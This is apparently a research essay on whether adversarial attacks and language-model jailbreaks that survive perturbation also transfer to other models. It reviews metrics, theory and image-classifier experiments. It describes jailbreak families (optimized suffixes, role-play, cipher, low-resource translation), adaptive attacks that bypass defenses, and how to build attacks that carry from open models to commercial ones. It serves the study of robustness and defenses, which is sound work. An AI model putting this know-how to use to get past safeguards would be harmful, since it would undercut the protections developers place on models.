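# Do jailbreaks that survive perturbation also transfer across models?

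## What it means for an attack to be robust and to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, pixel changes that a person would not notice can make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, put a photograph of a washing machine in the wrong category. Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent for language models such as chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets an answer anyway. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Researchers usually measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants.

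An attack is robust if it keeps working after small changes, such as a crop of the image or a few misspelled words. It transfers if it also works on models other than the one the attacker used to make it. Robustness matters because many services compress images or reformat text before passing them to the model, so an attack that breaks at the smallest change is of little use there. Transfer matters because an attacker with no inside access to a commercial model can prepare an attack on a freely downloadable one and then try it on the commercial one. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), lists two separate characteristics of adversarial images. They often fool other models trained for the same task, and they easily lose their effect after a rotation, a shift or a change of lighting. Taken at face value, this means attacks can transfer despite being fragile, but it leaves open whether more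 robust attacks would transfer more.

### Attack robustness, and the other robustness

An attack's robustness is how often it still works after its input changes. A simple way to measure this is to take an attack that works on a given model, make many altered copies, run each on the same model, and report the share that still work.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) calls this share "adversariality". It is the probability that the model assigns a randomly transformed copy of an attack to the category the attacker picked, where the transformations come from a chosen set, such as rotations, brightness changes and added noise. For flat images, the paper estimated it from 1,000 random transformations of each attack. An older measure, the "destruction rate", comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio,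 2016). Among images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the fraction that the model gets right again after a transformation such as printing and photographing. The survival rate is one minus the destruction rate.

Adversariality scores a single attack over many altered copies, while the destruction rate scores a batch of attacks, in the simplest case with one altered copy of each. The two measures also define success differently. If the model puts an altered image in a third category, neither the true one nor the attacker's, Kurakin and colleagues count the attack as surviving and Athalye and colleagues count it as failing. Any such rate depends on how harsh the alterations are, so calling an attack "80% robust" means very little without describing them.

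A language model can answer a prompt once and refuse the same prompt the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each harmful request without changing the request, and the attack success rate reached 50% with a language model as the judge. A robustness test on text therefore needs a control in which the tester sends the unaltered attack as many times as the altered copies. If the attack works six times in ten in both cases, the alterations have not weakened it.

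Several recent measures deal with this randomness and are easy to confuse with attack robustness. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if all of a fixed number of repeated evaluations come out harmful. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak's strength (its average score over ten answers) from its success (the best score among the ten). Both concern consistency when the input stays the same, so a jailbreak could be perfectly consistent and still fail if one character changes.

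"Robustness" also has an older meaning, how well a model resists attacks aimed at it, and researchers regularly use the word in both senses. In the title of Athalye and colleagues' paper, it describes the attack. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), it describes the "slightly-robust" network on which the attacker builds the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "jailbreak robustness" to mean the model's resistance, and its experiment keeps the jailbreak fixed while varying the context around it. So "robustness improves transfer" can describe two unrelated experiments, one that makes the attack itself more robust and one that builds the attack on a more robust model.

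### Transfer

An attack transfers when it was made on one model, the source model, and also works on another, the target model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as transferable between two models if it produces harmful behavior in both. A simple measure of transfer is the percentage of attacks successful on the source model that also work on the target model.

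Published transfer rates often use a different denominator. Cai and colleagues average over all the harmful requests in their set, so an attack that never worked on the source model lowers the rate as much as one that worked there but didn't transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the share of all its adversarial images that fool the target model, whether or not they fooled the source model. Either choice is defensible for its purpose, but a low rate from such a study may reflect weak attacks rather than poor transfer.

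An attack can also transfer between two models much more often in one direction than in the other. With one multi-step attack method, Wu and colleagues found that images made on the classifier DenseNet-121 fooled another, VGG-13, 58.7% of the time, while images made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. That gap is hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey's description of adversarial examples as fooling a second model "with a similar probability".

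*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) helps show how high a transfer rate could reasonably go. The researchers trained 150 small language models to refuse harmful requests and ran published jailbreak prompts on all of them. They called a prompt reliable on a model if the model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable 75.0% of the time on a near-copy, which shared the same pretraining run (the long first phase of training on general text) and differed only in the order of its later training examples. The rate was 60.9% for a model from a fresh pretraining run on the same data and 58.7% for a model pretrained on different data. None of the prompts were developed on these 150 models, so the study measures shared weaknesses rather than transfer in the strict sense. Still,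 if near-copies reach only 75% on a strict criterion, a transfer rate of 60% between unrelated models would be high.

Transfer across models is also distinct from success on new requests. An attack built around one harmful request may also work for other requests on the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call this "intra-model transfer" and reserve "inter-model transfer" for success on other models. NIST uses "universal" for attacks that work on a range of requests and "transferable" for attacks that work on other models, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) likewise defines a universal jailbreak by the requests it covers. Universality is evidence about one model's weaknesses, and "transfer" here means only success on another model.

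Both rates also depend on how accurately a person or program judges whether an attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The mean attack success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the answers for key phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the same attacks by a stricter standard. A lenient judge can therefore make almost any attack appear both robust and transferable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that two success rates are comparable only if they are valid estimates of comparable quantities. By that standard, a rate from one try per prompt is not comparable with a rate from the best of many tries.

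### Ten invented attacks

The data in the table below are made up. An attacker builds ten attacks on a source model, makes ten altered copies of each attack that works there, and then tries all ten originals on a target model.

| Attack | Works on source model | Altered copies that still work on source model (of 10) | Works on target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | no |
| B | yes | 10 | no |
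| C | yes | 9 | no |
| D | yes | 9 | no |
| E | yes | 4 | yes |
| F | yes | 3 | no |
| G | yes | 2 | yes |
| H | yes | 1 | no |
| I | no | – | yes |
| J | no | – | no |

Eight attacks work on the source model, and they have 80 altered copies in total. Of these copies, 48 still work, so average attack robustness is 60%. Two of the eight attacks, E and G, also work on the target model, so the transfer rate is 25%. Dividing by all ten attacks instead, as Cai and colleagues divide by all requests, gives 20%. The rate is 30% if we count every success on the target model out of the ten attacks, including attack I, which failed on the source model.

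In this table, only fragile attacks transfer. Attacks A to D are very robust, with 38 of 40 copies surviving, but none of them transfers. Attacks E to H are fragile, with 10 of 40 surviving, and half of them transfer. If A and B had worked on the target model instead of E and G, the overall rates would still be 60% for survival and 25% for transfer, but only robust attacks would transfer. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the two averages, so they have to record both properties for each attack.

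### Defenses, and the attacks they face

Adversarial training and perturbation defenses put different demands on an attacker. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. The aim is model robustness, though NIST notes that the training usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. A perturbation defense changes the input instead of the model. In randomized smoothing, a technique for classifiers, the system adds random noise to copies of the input to estimate which answer the model gives most often, and returns that answer. An attack gets past such a defense only if it works on most of the altered copies, so attack robustness is nearly a requirement.

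For text, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formalizes fragility by calling a string added to a prompt "k-unstable" if the jailbreak fails when k or more of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. This is an idealization, since real strings may not have such a sharp threshold, but it supports a mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defense that alters copies of a prompt and pools the answers.

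Guarantees and test results of this kind depend on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is made with knowledge of the defense it must bypass. NIST reports that one research team used such attacks to get around 13 published defenses.

Jailbreaks work in different ways, which could easily distort a study of robustness and transfer. A suffix attack adds a short string that a computer search has optimized, usually meaningless to a human reader. A semantic jailbreak is readable and works through its meaning or framing, for example by asking the model to play a character who would not refuse. Changing one letter would probably damage an optimized string more than a semantic jailbreak. Some attacks fit neither description well. A request in cipher depends on its meaning, but a person cannot read it at a glance and each character may matter. A study that pools all these kinds may find that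 robust jailbreaks transfer better merely because one kind scores higher on both measures.

### Three claims

The question whether robust attacks also transfer contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does not settle the others.

The co-occurrence claim is that attacks which survive alteration on their source model also tend to work on other models. Researchers can test it by measuring both properties on the same set of existing attacks. If robust attacks transferred no more often than fragile ones, within a single type of jailbreak and on comparable requests, that would count against the claim. Even if they did transfer more often, the attacks' initial strength could explain the whole pattern, because an attack that barely works on its source model may fail after any alteration and also fail on other models.

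The causal claim is that making an attack more robust makes it transfer better. There are theoretical reasons to think it might, some based on flatness, meaning that the attacker's objective changes little when the attacked input moves slightly. Testing the claim requires an intervention. A researcher makes two versions of an attack with the same method and the same limit on visible change, optimizes only one to survive alterations, and compares how often each works on other models. If the optimized version survives alterations far more often but transfers no better, the claim is wrong for that setting. Angell and colleagues used an intervention to study a different cause. They first observed that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations, then trained source models to imitate the harmless answers of target models and found that transfer improved.

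The defense claim is that defenses that only robust attacks can pass increase the danger to other models. It is the most consequential of the three claims and the hardest to test, because a higher transfer rate among the surviving attacks would not establish it. In the rearranged table, A and B are the attacks that transfer. If a defense stops everything except A to D, the transfer rate among the surviving attacks rises from 25% to 50%, but the number of attacks that work on both models stays at two, because filtering alone cannot create a dangerous attack.

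The defense increases the danger only if it leads attackers to make attacks they would not otherwise have made, and those attacks work on other models. This could be tested by giving two groups of attackers equal time and computing power, with only one group facing the defense, and counting how many attacks from each group succeed on undefended or differently defended models. If the group facing the defense produces no more of these attacks, the claim fails. Even if it produces more, their ability to survive perturbation may not be what makes them transfer. The defense might push attackers from suffixes to semantic jailbreaks, which might transfer for reasons unrelated to surviving a changed character.

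## Theories of why the two properties might go together

Researchers have offered three main arguments for expecting an attack that survives changes to its input to work on other models too. All three come from work on image classifiers, where the attacker usually uses the gradient of the source model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is for a given image, and the gradient shows how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower it. The attacker changes the image step by step to raise the loss, within a limit on how visible the changes can be. An image made this way often fits the source model so closely that it works on few other models. Each argument gives a reason why attacks that survive small changes might fit the source model less closely.

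### Averaging out one model's quirks

Wu and colleagues set out the smoothing argument in 2018. It starts from "shattered gradients", meaning that the gradient can change abruptly between neighboring images even in an accurate classifier. Two accurate classifiers should have broadly similar loss surfaces, since both approximate the same true categories, but Wu and colleagues hypothesized that the fine fluctuations are specific to each model. If so, an attacker who follows the raw gradient uses up part of the allowed change to the image on fluctuations that the target model does not have.

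Their remedy replaces the loss J at a candidate image x′ with its average over noisy copies of that image:

S(x′) = E[J(x′ + ξ)], where ξ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here ξ is random noise added to every pixel value, σ is its typical size, and E is the average over all such noise. The gradient of S is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, so fluctuations narrower than the noise mostly cancel and the broad slope remains. An image that maximizes S has a high average loss under added noise, which makes it a robust attack. Wu and colleagues expected such an attack to transfer to another model too. Athalye and colleagues had already used a similar average, over rotations and other transformations, but only to make attacks robust.

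*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change once the attacker averages over Gaussian noise, and the bound falls as the noise level σ grows. But the target model does not necessarily share a smoother gradient.

An invented one-dimensional example shows the gap. Suppose the loss shared by both models has a constant slope of 1, and the source model adds a ripple, 0.1 × sin(30x). The source model's slope swings between −2 and 4, so at some points following it would move the attacker in the wrong direction. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 multiplies a ripple of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2), which is about 0.01 here, so the averaged slope stays between 0.97 and 1.03. Now suppose the source model's ripple is broader, sin(3x). The raw slope swings over the same range, but the same noise removes only about 4% of the ripple. Averaging removes fluctuations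 because they are narrow, whether or not other models share them. More noise would remove the broad ripple too, along with any shared features of the same width.

The smoothing argument works to the extent that source and target differ mainly in fine detail. Wu and colleagues have some evidence that they do, since the averaged gradient of a source classifier pointed closer to the target's gradient than the raw one did. The argument also helps explain why they found that attacks between two classifiers often transferred better in one direction than the other. The similarity of two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference, but the roughness of the source model's loss can.

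### One model standing in for many

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, treat making an attack as a kind of training. An attacker adjusts an image to fool a source model and hopes that it also fools new models, much as a developer adjusts a model's parameters to fit training data and hopes that the model does well on new data. More training data usually helps the developer, so more source models should help the attacker. Because training many models takes a lot of computation, Lin and colleagues proposed a substitute that takes less, called model augmentation. It puts a transformation T in front of a classifier f, and the result, f′(x) = f(T(x)), is formally a new model.

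The classifier f′ applies the perturbation T to its input and then runs the original classifier. An attack survives T on the original classifier exactly when it fools f′, so surviving perturbation is already a form of transfer, though only to close variants of the source model. The argument still depends on the empirical premise that an attack that fools many such variants will also fool separately trained models.

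Lin and colleagues require T to leave the loss roughly unchanged for any input. They checked this on 1,000 ordinary photographs and found that multiplying all pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 made little difference to the average loss. But useful transformations keep ordinary images recognizable while disturbing attacks. If T also left the loss unchanged on attacked images, as the requirement literally demands, an attack would affect every f′ just as it affects f, and the extra models would add nothing.

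A larger problem is that the model variants created by transforming the input all share one set of learned parameters. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, split the source model into an early part that extracts features and a later part that classifies them. Every transformed image passes through both parts. Two copies may look different to a person and still produce nearly identical early features, so the second gives the attacker little new information. Where the features do differ, the difference may be specific to the source model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, criticize a similar redundancy and prefer to combine source models with different architectures and training methods.

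A standard statistical formula can show roughly how much redundancy could matter. The average of n quantities, with every pair correlated at ρ, is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the weaknesses of 20 transformed copies of a model correlated at 0.9, the copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent models, and adding more would hardly change that. The 0.9 is only an example, and I know of no measured value.

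This argument carries over to language models more easily than the smoothing argument does. A chatbot with a paraphrasing program in front of it is a different system from the chatbot alone, whereas text has no equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel. However, the two systems share everything the chatbot learned about refusing. Ball and colleagues look for the causes of suffix transfer in models' internal activations, and two chatbots could differ in those activations while handling typos equally well.

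### Flat solutions generalize

A trained network whose loss barely changes when its parameters change slightly often does better on new data than one whose loss rises sharply. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) applies this idea to attacks. It assumes that between two adversarial versions of the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient nearby will tend to transfer better. The intuition is that the target model's loss surface resembles a slightly shifted copy of the source model's. An attack on a broad plateau would therefore still produce a high loss on the target model, while an attack on a narrow peak might not.

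Ge and colleagues call this an assumption and support it by experiment. Penalizing steep gradients raised the average success rate on seven target models by 5.3% with one attack method and 7.2% with another. The analogy behind the assumption is questionable, however. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that sharp networks can do well on new data, and that flatness and generalization do not correlate strongly in large networks.

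Flatness is also different from attack robustness, because an attack can be flat and weak. If an attack sits 0.1 above the level at which it stops working, on a slope of 0.2, moving one unit in the wrong direction defeats it. An attack that sits 5 above that level survives the same movement even on a slope of 3. For this reason, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, look for regions where the loss is high on average and varies little. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that some methods for finding flat regions end up at lower peaks, which weakens the attack.

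Fan and colleagues give the most direct theoretical argument against relying on flatness. They prove an upper bound on the average squared difference between the target model's loss and the source model's loss on an attacked image. The bound is the sum of three terms. The first measures how much the two models differ on the original images, in both loss and gradient. The second is the squared gradient of the source model at the attacked image, and the third is the curvature there, meaning how fast the gradient changes. The proof assumes that the attacker's change is small, that the source model has a common type of architecture, and that the attack does at least as well on the source model as on the target. It also assumes that natural images follow a well-behaved probability distribution in which attacked images are rarer than the originals.

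They use the function sin(x²) as an illustration. Its peaks near x = 1.25 and x = 2.80 both have height 1 and slope 0. Moving 0.3 to the right lowers the height to 0.67 from the first peak and to −0.20 from the second, because the second curves far more sharply. An attacker who minimized only the slope would have no reason to prefer the first peak.

This is a good objection to measuring flatness by the slope at a single point. It is weaker against the definition Ge and colleagues use, because the steepest gradient in a neighborhood would reveal the sides of the second peak. Fan and colleagues' proposed attack also seeks low gradients throughout a neighborhood, so the two papers' positions differ less than their abstracts suggest.

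The model-difference term seems to me the more important part of Fan and colleagues' result. They expect it to be small in practice because both models do well on ordinary images, and they reason that models with similar losses have similar gradients. But similar losses don't guarantee similar gradients. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by 10. The smoothing argument starts from the observation that accurate classifiers have erratic gradients like this.

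### The 2025 bound, term by term

Two papers from 2025 combine flatness and the difference between models in one inequality. In both, a low attacker's loss means a successful attack, which is the reverse of the convention in the previous sections.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives a simpler derivation. Let B be the largest difference between the target model's loss and the source model's loss anywhere near the attack. Then the attack's loss on the target is at most its loss on the source plus B, whether or not the loss is flat there. The paper uses flatness only when it averages over altered copies of the attack, whose average loss on the target is at most the source loss plus a flatness term plus B. In this derivation, flatness helps guarantee that altered copies work on the target model, but not that the original attack does.

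Zheng and colleagues derive a probabilistic bound in which flatness has a more substantial role. They imagine one population of models from which the attacker draws K source models, and another population that contains the possible targets. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of source models,

average target loss ≤ source loss + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

| Term | What it measures | What lowers it |
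|---|---|---|
| Source loss | Average loss of the attack on the K source models | A stronger attack |
| Sharpness | Extra source loss at the worst point within distance ρ of the attack | A flatter attack |
| D/c₁ | How differently the two populations can respond to attacks that do well on the source population | Source models that better represent the targets |
| c₂r | A constant based on r, the highest average loss on the source population that the bound allows | Restricting the bound to stronger attacks |
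| Confidence term | Room for error because K models may not represent their population | More source models |

The constants c₁ and c₂ must satisfy a condition that ties them to the losses on the source population, and they allow some trade-off between their two terms. In the simplest version, the loss runs from 0 to 1, the c₂r term disappears, and c₁ can equal 1. D is then the largest difference in average loss between the two populations, over all attacks whose average loss on the source population is at most r.

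The bound assumes that the K source models are drawn independently from their population and that a single parameter space can represent every architecture involved. The usual theory of generalization requires training and test cases to come from the same distribution. The bound improves on applying that theory directly because it does not assume that targets resemble source models. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a source model and a target that learned from the same data but have very different architectures.

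Sharpness and the confidence term account for the gap between the K models the attacker has and other models from the same population. D accounts for the gap between that population and the targets. The bound therefore supports the flatness argument for transfer between similar models, but for different kinds of models it depends on D, which the attacker can't calculate. In the simplest version, D is the worst transfer gap that any attack with a low source loss could have, so knowing D would nearly answer the question of whether such attacks transfer.

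D can affect the bound more than flatness does, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the source loss is 0.05, the sharpness is 0.15 and D is 0.50, the bound on the target loss is 0.70, ignoring the confidence term. Making the attack perfectly flat lowers the bound to 0.55. Keeping the same attack but choosing source models that reduce D to 0.05 lowers it to 0.25. These are upper limits, so an attack with a higher bound could still transfer better than one with a lower bound.

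The confidence term is a further obstacle. It equals

√{ [ (d/2) · ln(1 + (γ²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln K / d))²) + ln(K/δ) + smaller terms ] / 2(K − 1) }

where d is the number of pixel values in the image and γ is the limit on how far the attacker may change each one. With a single source model, K − 1 is zero and there is no guarantee at all, although many transfer experiments use exactly one source model.

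Zheng and colleagues' main experiments use 200 source models and images with 268,203 pixel values. With δ at 5% and ρ equal to γ, the confidence term is about 15, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. A wider neighborhood lowers the term, which drops below 1 when ρ is about 19 times γ and is roughly 0.4 when ρ is 100 times γ. These ratios are less extreme than they sound, because ρ measures distance across the whole image and γ limits a single pixel value. But a wider neighborhood also raises the sharpness term, which depends on the worst point in the neighborhood. Once ρ reaches the distance between the attack and the original image, the neighborhood includes the original image, which contains no attack.

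The 200 models are also snapshots from five training runs, so they are not really independent. If they counted as only five models, the confidence term at the wider setting would be about 2.5, again too large to guarantee anything. The bound is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting how often an attack will transfer.

In at least one case, differences between models plausibly outweigh smoothness. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) considers source models with progressively stronger adversarial training, which makes a model's loss smoother but its gradients less like the target's. It conjectures that transfer improves at first because smoothness rises quickly, then declines because smoothness levels off while the gradients keep diverging. This is only indirect evidence about attack robustness because it concerns model robustness.

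### A toy case

As noted earlier, an attack's initial strength may explain both its robustness and its transfer. A simple statistical model can quantify this. In it, each attack has a margin m, the distance by which it clears the threshold for success on the source model. Altering the input adds standard normal noise to the margin, and the attack survives if the sum stays above zero. Its chance of surviving is Φ(m), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m.

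If a target model differs from the source only by similar noise, drawn independently, the chance of transfer is also Φ(m). If the target also lacks some features that the attack exploits, and those features contributed 2 units of margin, the chance is Φ(m − 2).

| | Weak attack (m = 0.5) | Strong attack (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Survives an alteration on the source model | 69% | 98% |
| Works on a target that differs only by noise | 69% | 98% |
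| Works on a target that also lacks the features | 7% | 50% |

The implicit-ensemble argument would be exactly right if all targets were noise-only, because an attacker could then infer the transfer rate directly from the survival rate. When features are missing, a 98% survival rate corresponds to only a 50% transfer rate. In both cases, the strong attack still transfers more often than the weak one.

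Robustness can appear to cause transfer when the margin causes both. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of weak and strong attacks and tests one altered copy of each. On the target that lacks the features, attacks transfer 32% of the time if their copy survived and 10% if it failed. The margin accounts for the entire difference, because the transfer rate is 7% for weak attacks and 50% for strong ones, whether or not the copy survived.

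Whether making an attack more robust also improves its transfer therefore depends on how the attacker does it. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 2 improves both survival and transfer. Keeping the margin at 0.5 and halving the attack's sensitivity to noise on the source model, which is roughly what flattening does, raises survival from 69% to 84%. If the sensitivity on the target stays the same, transfer to the target that lacks the features remains at 7%. If the sensitivity halves there too, transfer falls to about 0.1%, because the weak attack works on that target only when the noise happens to help it enough, which is now less likely.

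## Experiments that make adversarial images more robust

Several teams have made adversarial images more tolerant of noise, compression or resizing and then counted how often the images fooled other models. Transfer usually improved, sometimes a great deal. However, in a large 2026 experiment, the same treatment improved transfer from an ordinary source model but reduced it from an adversarially trained one.

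### One step or many

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the cropped photos to the classifier Inception v3. They compared a one-step attack, which changes every pixel once by the full permitted amount, with two iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. One iterative attack was designed to cause any wrong answer, and the other to produce the category to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

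When pixel changes were limited to 16 of 255 brightness levels, printing and photographing the images undid 12.5% of successful one-step attacks, 40.4% of successful ordinary iterative attacks and 72.2% of successful least-likely-category attacks (the "destruction rate"). The least-likely-category attack was by far the strongest before printing, when the model classified only 1.0% of its images correctly, compared with 36.3% of the one-step images. After printing, the model correctly classified 60.0% of the least-likely-category images and 36.4% of the one-step images.

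Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterative attacks depend on finely tuned pixel values that a camera does not preserve. A second version of the experiment, limited to attacks that had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence, supports this. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step method but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterative methods. The pattern was the same at all four limits on pixel change, although each condition had only 102 images. High confidence on the source model is therefore a poor guide to the margin in the toy model above, at least for iterative attacks.

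The experiment did not compare how well one-step and iterative attacks transfer, and other researchers' results conflict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, found that one-step images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 23.5% of the time, and iterative images only 14.8%. Wu and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Their iterative images made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-101 50.7% of the time, against 34.4% for one-step images. Both teams used 5,000 photographs that all the tested models classified correctly, and both limited pixel changes to 15 levels. The choice of source model may explain the conflict, because Wu and colleagues also found that one-step images transferred better than iterative ones from VGG networks to ResNets or DenseNets.

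*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. A one-step attack left the network FCN8 with 65.8% of its normal performance, while an iterative attack left it with 84.9%. On the source model, which was used to create the adversarial images, the iterative attack did much more damage than the one-step attack. But only the iterative attack aimed for a particular wrong label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of iteration.

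One-step attacks are thus more robust, but they transfer better in some settings and worse in others. The two kinds of attack also differ in strength on the source model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness.

### Averaging over noise

Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test, based on the smoothing argument. At each step, their attack averaged the gradient over 20 copies of the image with added noise (standard deviation of 15 brightness levels). The ordinary attack took 100 small steps with one gradient each, and the averaged attack took 5 larger steps with 20 gradients each, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The table gives the share of all attacked images that fooled the target model.

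| Source model | Target model | Ordinary attack | Noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Because the number of gradients is equal, the attacks differ in the number and size of their steps as well as in the noise. The team's other results suggest that the steps matter little. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, 100 small steps without noise succeeded 62.2% of the time, 5 large steps without noise 58.7%, and 5 large steps with noise 82.2%. (The 58.7% comes from a separate experiment with its own random sample of photographs.)

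The one-step version of the experiment is even cleaner because both attacks move the pixels once and by the same amount, so only the direction of the change differs. Averaging over noise raised the transfer rate from 34.4% to 66.7% for images made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152. This is close to the intervention needed to test the causal claim.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the averaged images were more robust. They rotated, blurred and JPEG-compressed the images and added noise to them. In each case the destruction rate was well below that of ordinary attacks, even though the optimization had involved only noise. They name DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-34 as the target for this test, which suggests that they measured survival on the target model. If so, the result covers only attacks that had already transferred and doesn't establish how robust the images were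 on the model used to make them.

They concluded that images robust to Gaussian noise "tend to have stronger cross-model generalization", and left open whether robustness to other changes would help too. Two of their results suggest that more robustness doesn't always bring more transfer. First, transfer peaked at a noise level of about 15 for one source model and 20 for another, then declined. An attack optimized against heavier noise presumably tolerates heavier noise, so robustness probably kept rising past the peak while transfer fell.

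Second, averaging hardly helped when the source model was LeNet, a small network that classified only 76.9% of test images correctly in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Transfer from LeNet to a DenseNet rose from 30.6% to 31.3%, while transfer from a ResNet to the same DenseNet rose from 85.9% to 97.6%. Wu and colleagues think LeNet's boundaries between categories differ too much from those of accurate models. Averaging can remove a source model's quirks, but it can't add features the model never learned.

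The experiment is good evidence that optimizing an image to survive noise can improve its transfer, but weaker evidence that survival causes the improvement. The averaged gradient also points closer to the target model's gradient, so the attack could transfer better for that reason, with robustness as a by-product.

### Robust to what?

Wu and colleagues found that robustness to noise extended to three other changes, but Arnab and colleagues found that increasing robustness to one change can reduce robustness to another. Arnab and colleagues made five versions of an iterative attack on the segmentation network Deeplab v2. One was an ordinary attack. They optimized each of the other four to survive one type of random change, then applied every type of change to all five versions. The scores below are the percentage overlap between the network's labeled regions and the correct ones, so a lower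 score means a stronger attack.

| Attack optimized to survive | No change | JPEG | Blur | Color jitter | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5 | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| JPEG | 11.6 | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 |
| Color jitter | 12.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Grayscale | 24.4 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |

The attack optimized for JPEG compression survives compression far better than the ordinary attack, scoring 19.7 against 47.7 (lower scores mean stronger attacks). After conversion to grayscale, it is much weaker than the ordinary attack, scoring 50.0 against 25.2. The attack optimized for grayscale holds up well under all four changes, but it is the weakest of the five when nobody alters the image. Arnab and colleagues had no explanation for why some changes generalize so much better than others. An experiment that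 tests only one change could therefore rank attacks incorrectly by general robustness, which would distort any correlation between robustness and transfer.

Those five attacks all ran on one network, but another experiment in the same paper tested transfer. Deeplab v2 can process an image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same learned parameters. Arnab and colleagues made one iterative attack at full size only and another at all three sizes together, then measured how much normal performance each network kept.

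| Network under attack | Attack made at full size | Attack made at three sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Deeplab v2 at full size | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| Deeplab v2 at 75% size | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| Deeplab v2 at 50% size | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| FCN8 with a ResNet base | 80.3% | 74.1% |
| FCN8 with a VGG base | 84.9% | 78.5% |

The attack was nearly harmless at half size, but using three sizes made it highly damaging. The gain in transfer to the two FCN8 networks was only about six percentage points. A much larger effect was possible, since an attack made directly on the VGG version of FCN8 cut its performance to 15.2%. This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of a very large gain in robustness with a small gain in transfer. It also fits the objection that altered copies of one model share too much to stand in for separately trained models.

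### Random resizing

Xie and colleagues found that resizing increased transfer much more in image classification. Before computing the gradient at each step of an iterative attack, their method has a 50% chance of enlarging the image by a random amount, up to about 10%, and padding its edges. With Inception-v3 as the source model, this raised the success rate from 14.8% to 35.5% on Inception-v4 and from 8.9% to 21.4% on ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 as the source, success on Inception-v3 rose from 20.8% to 53.8%. The rates cover all attacked images, and nearly all the attacks worked on their source model with or without resizing.

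When the researchers attacked six source models together and resized the images more often, transfer to a seventh model rose while success on the source models fell. With Inception-v3 as the seventh model, resizing half the time raised transfer from 43.7% to 69.9% and cut success on the source models from 96.6% to 88.9%. Stronger attacks on the source models can't easily explain this gain.

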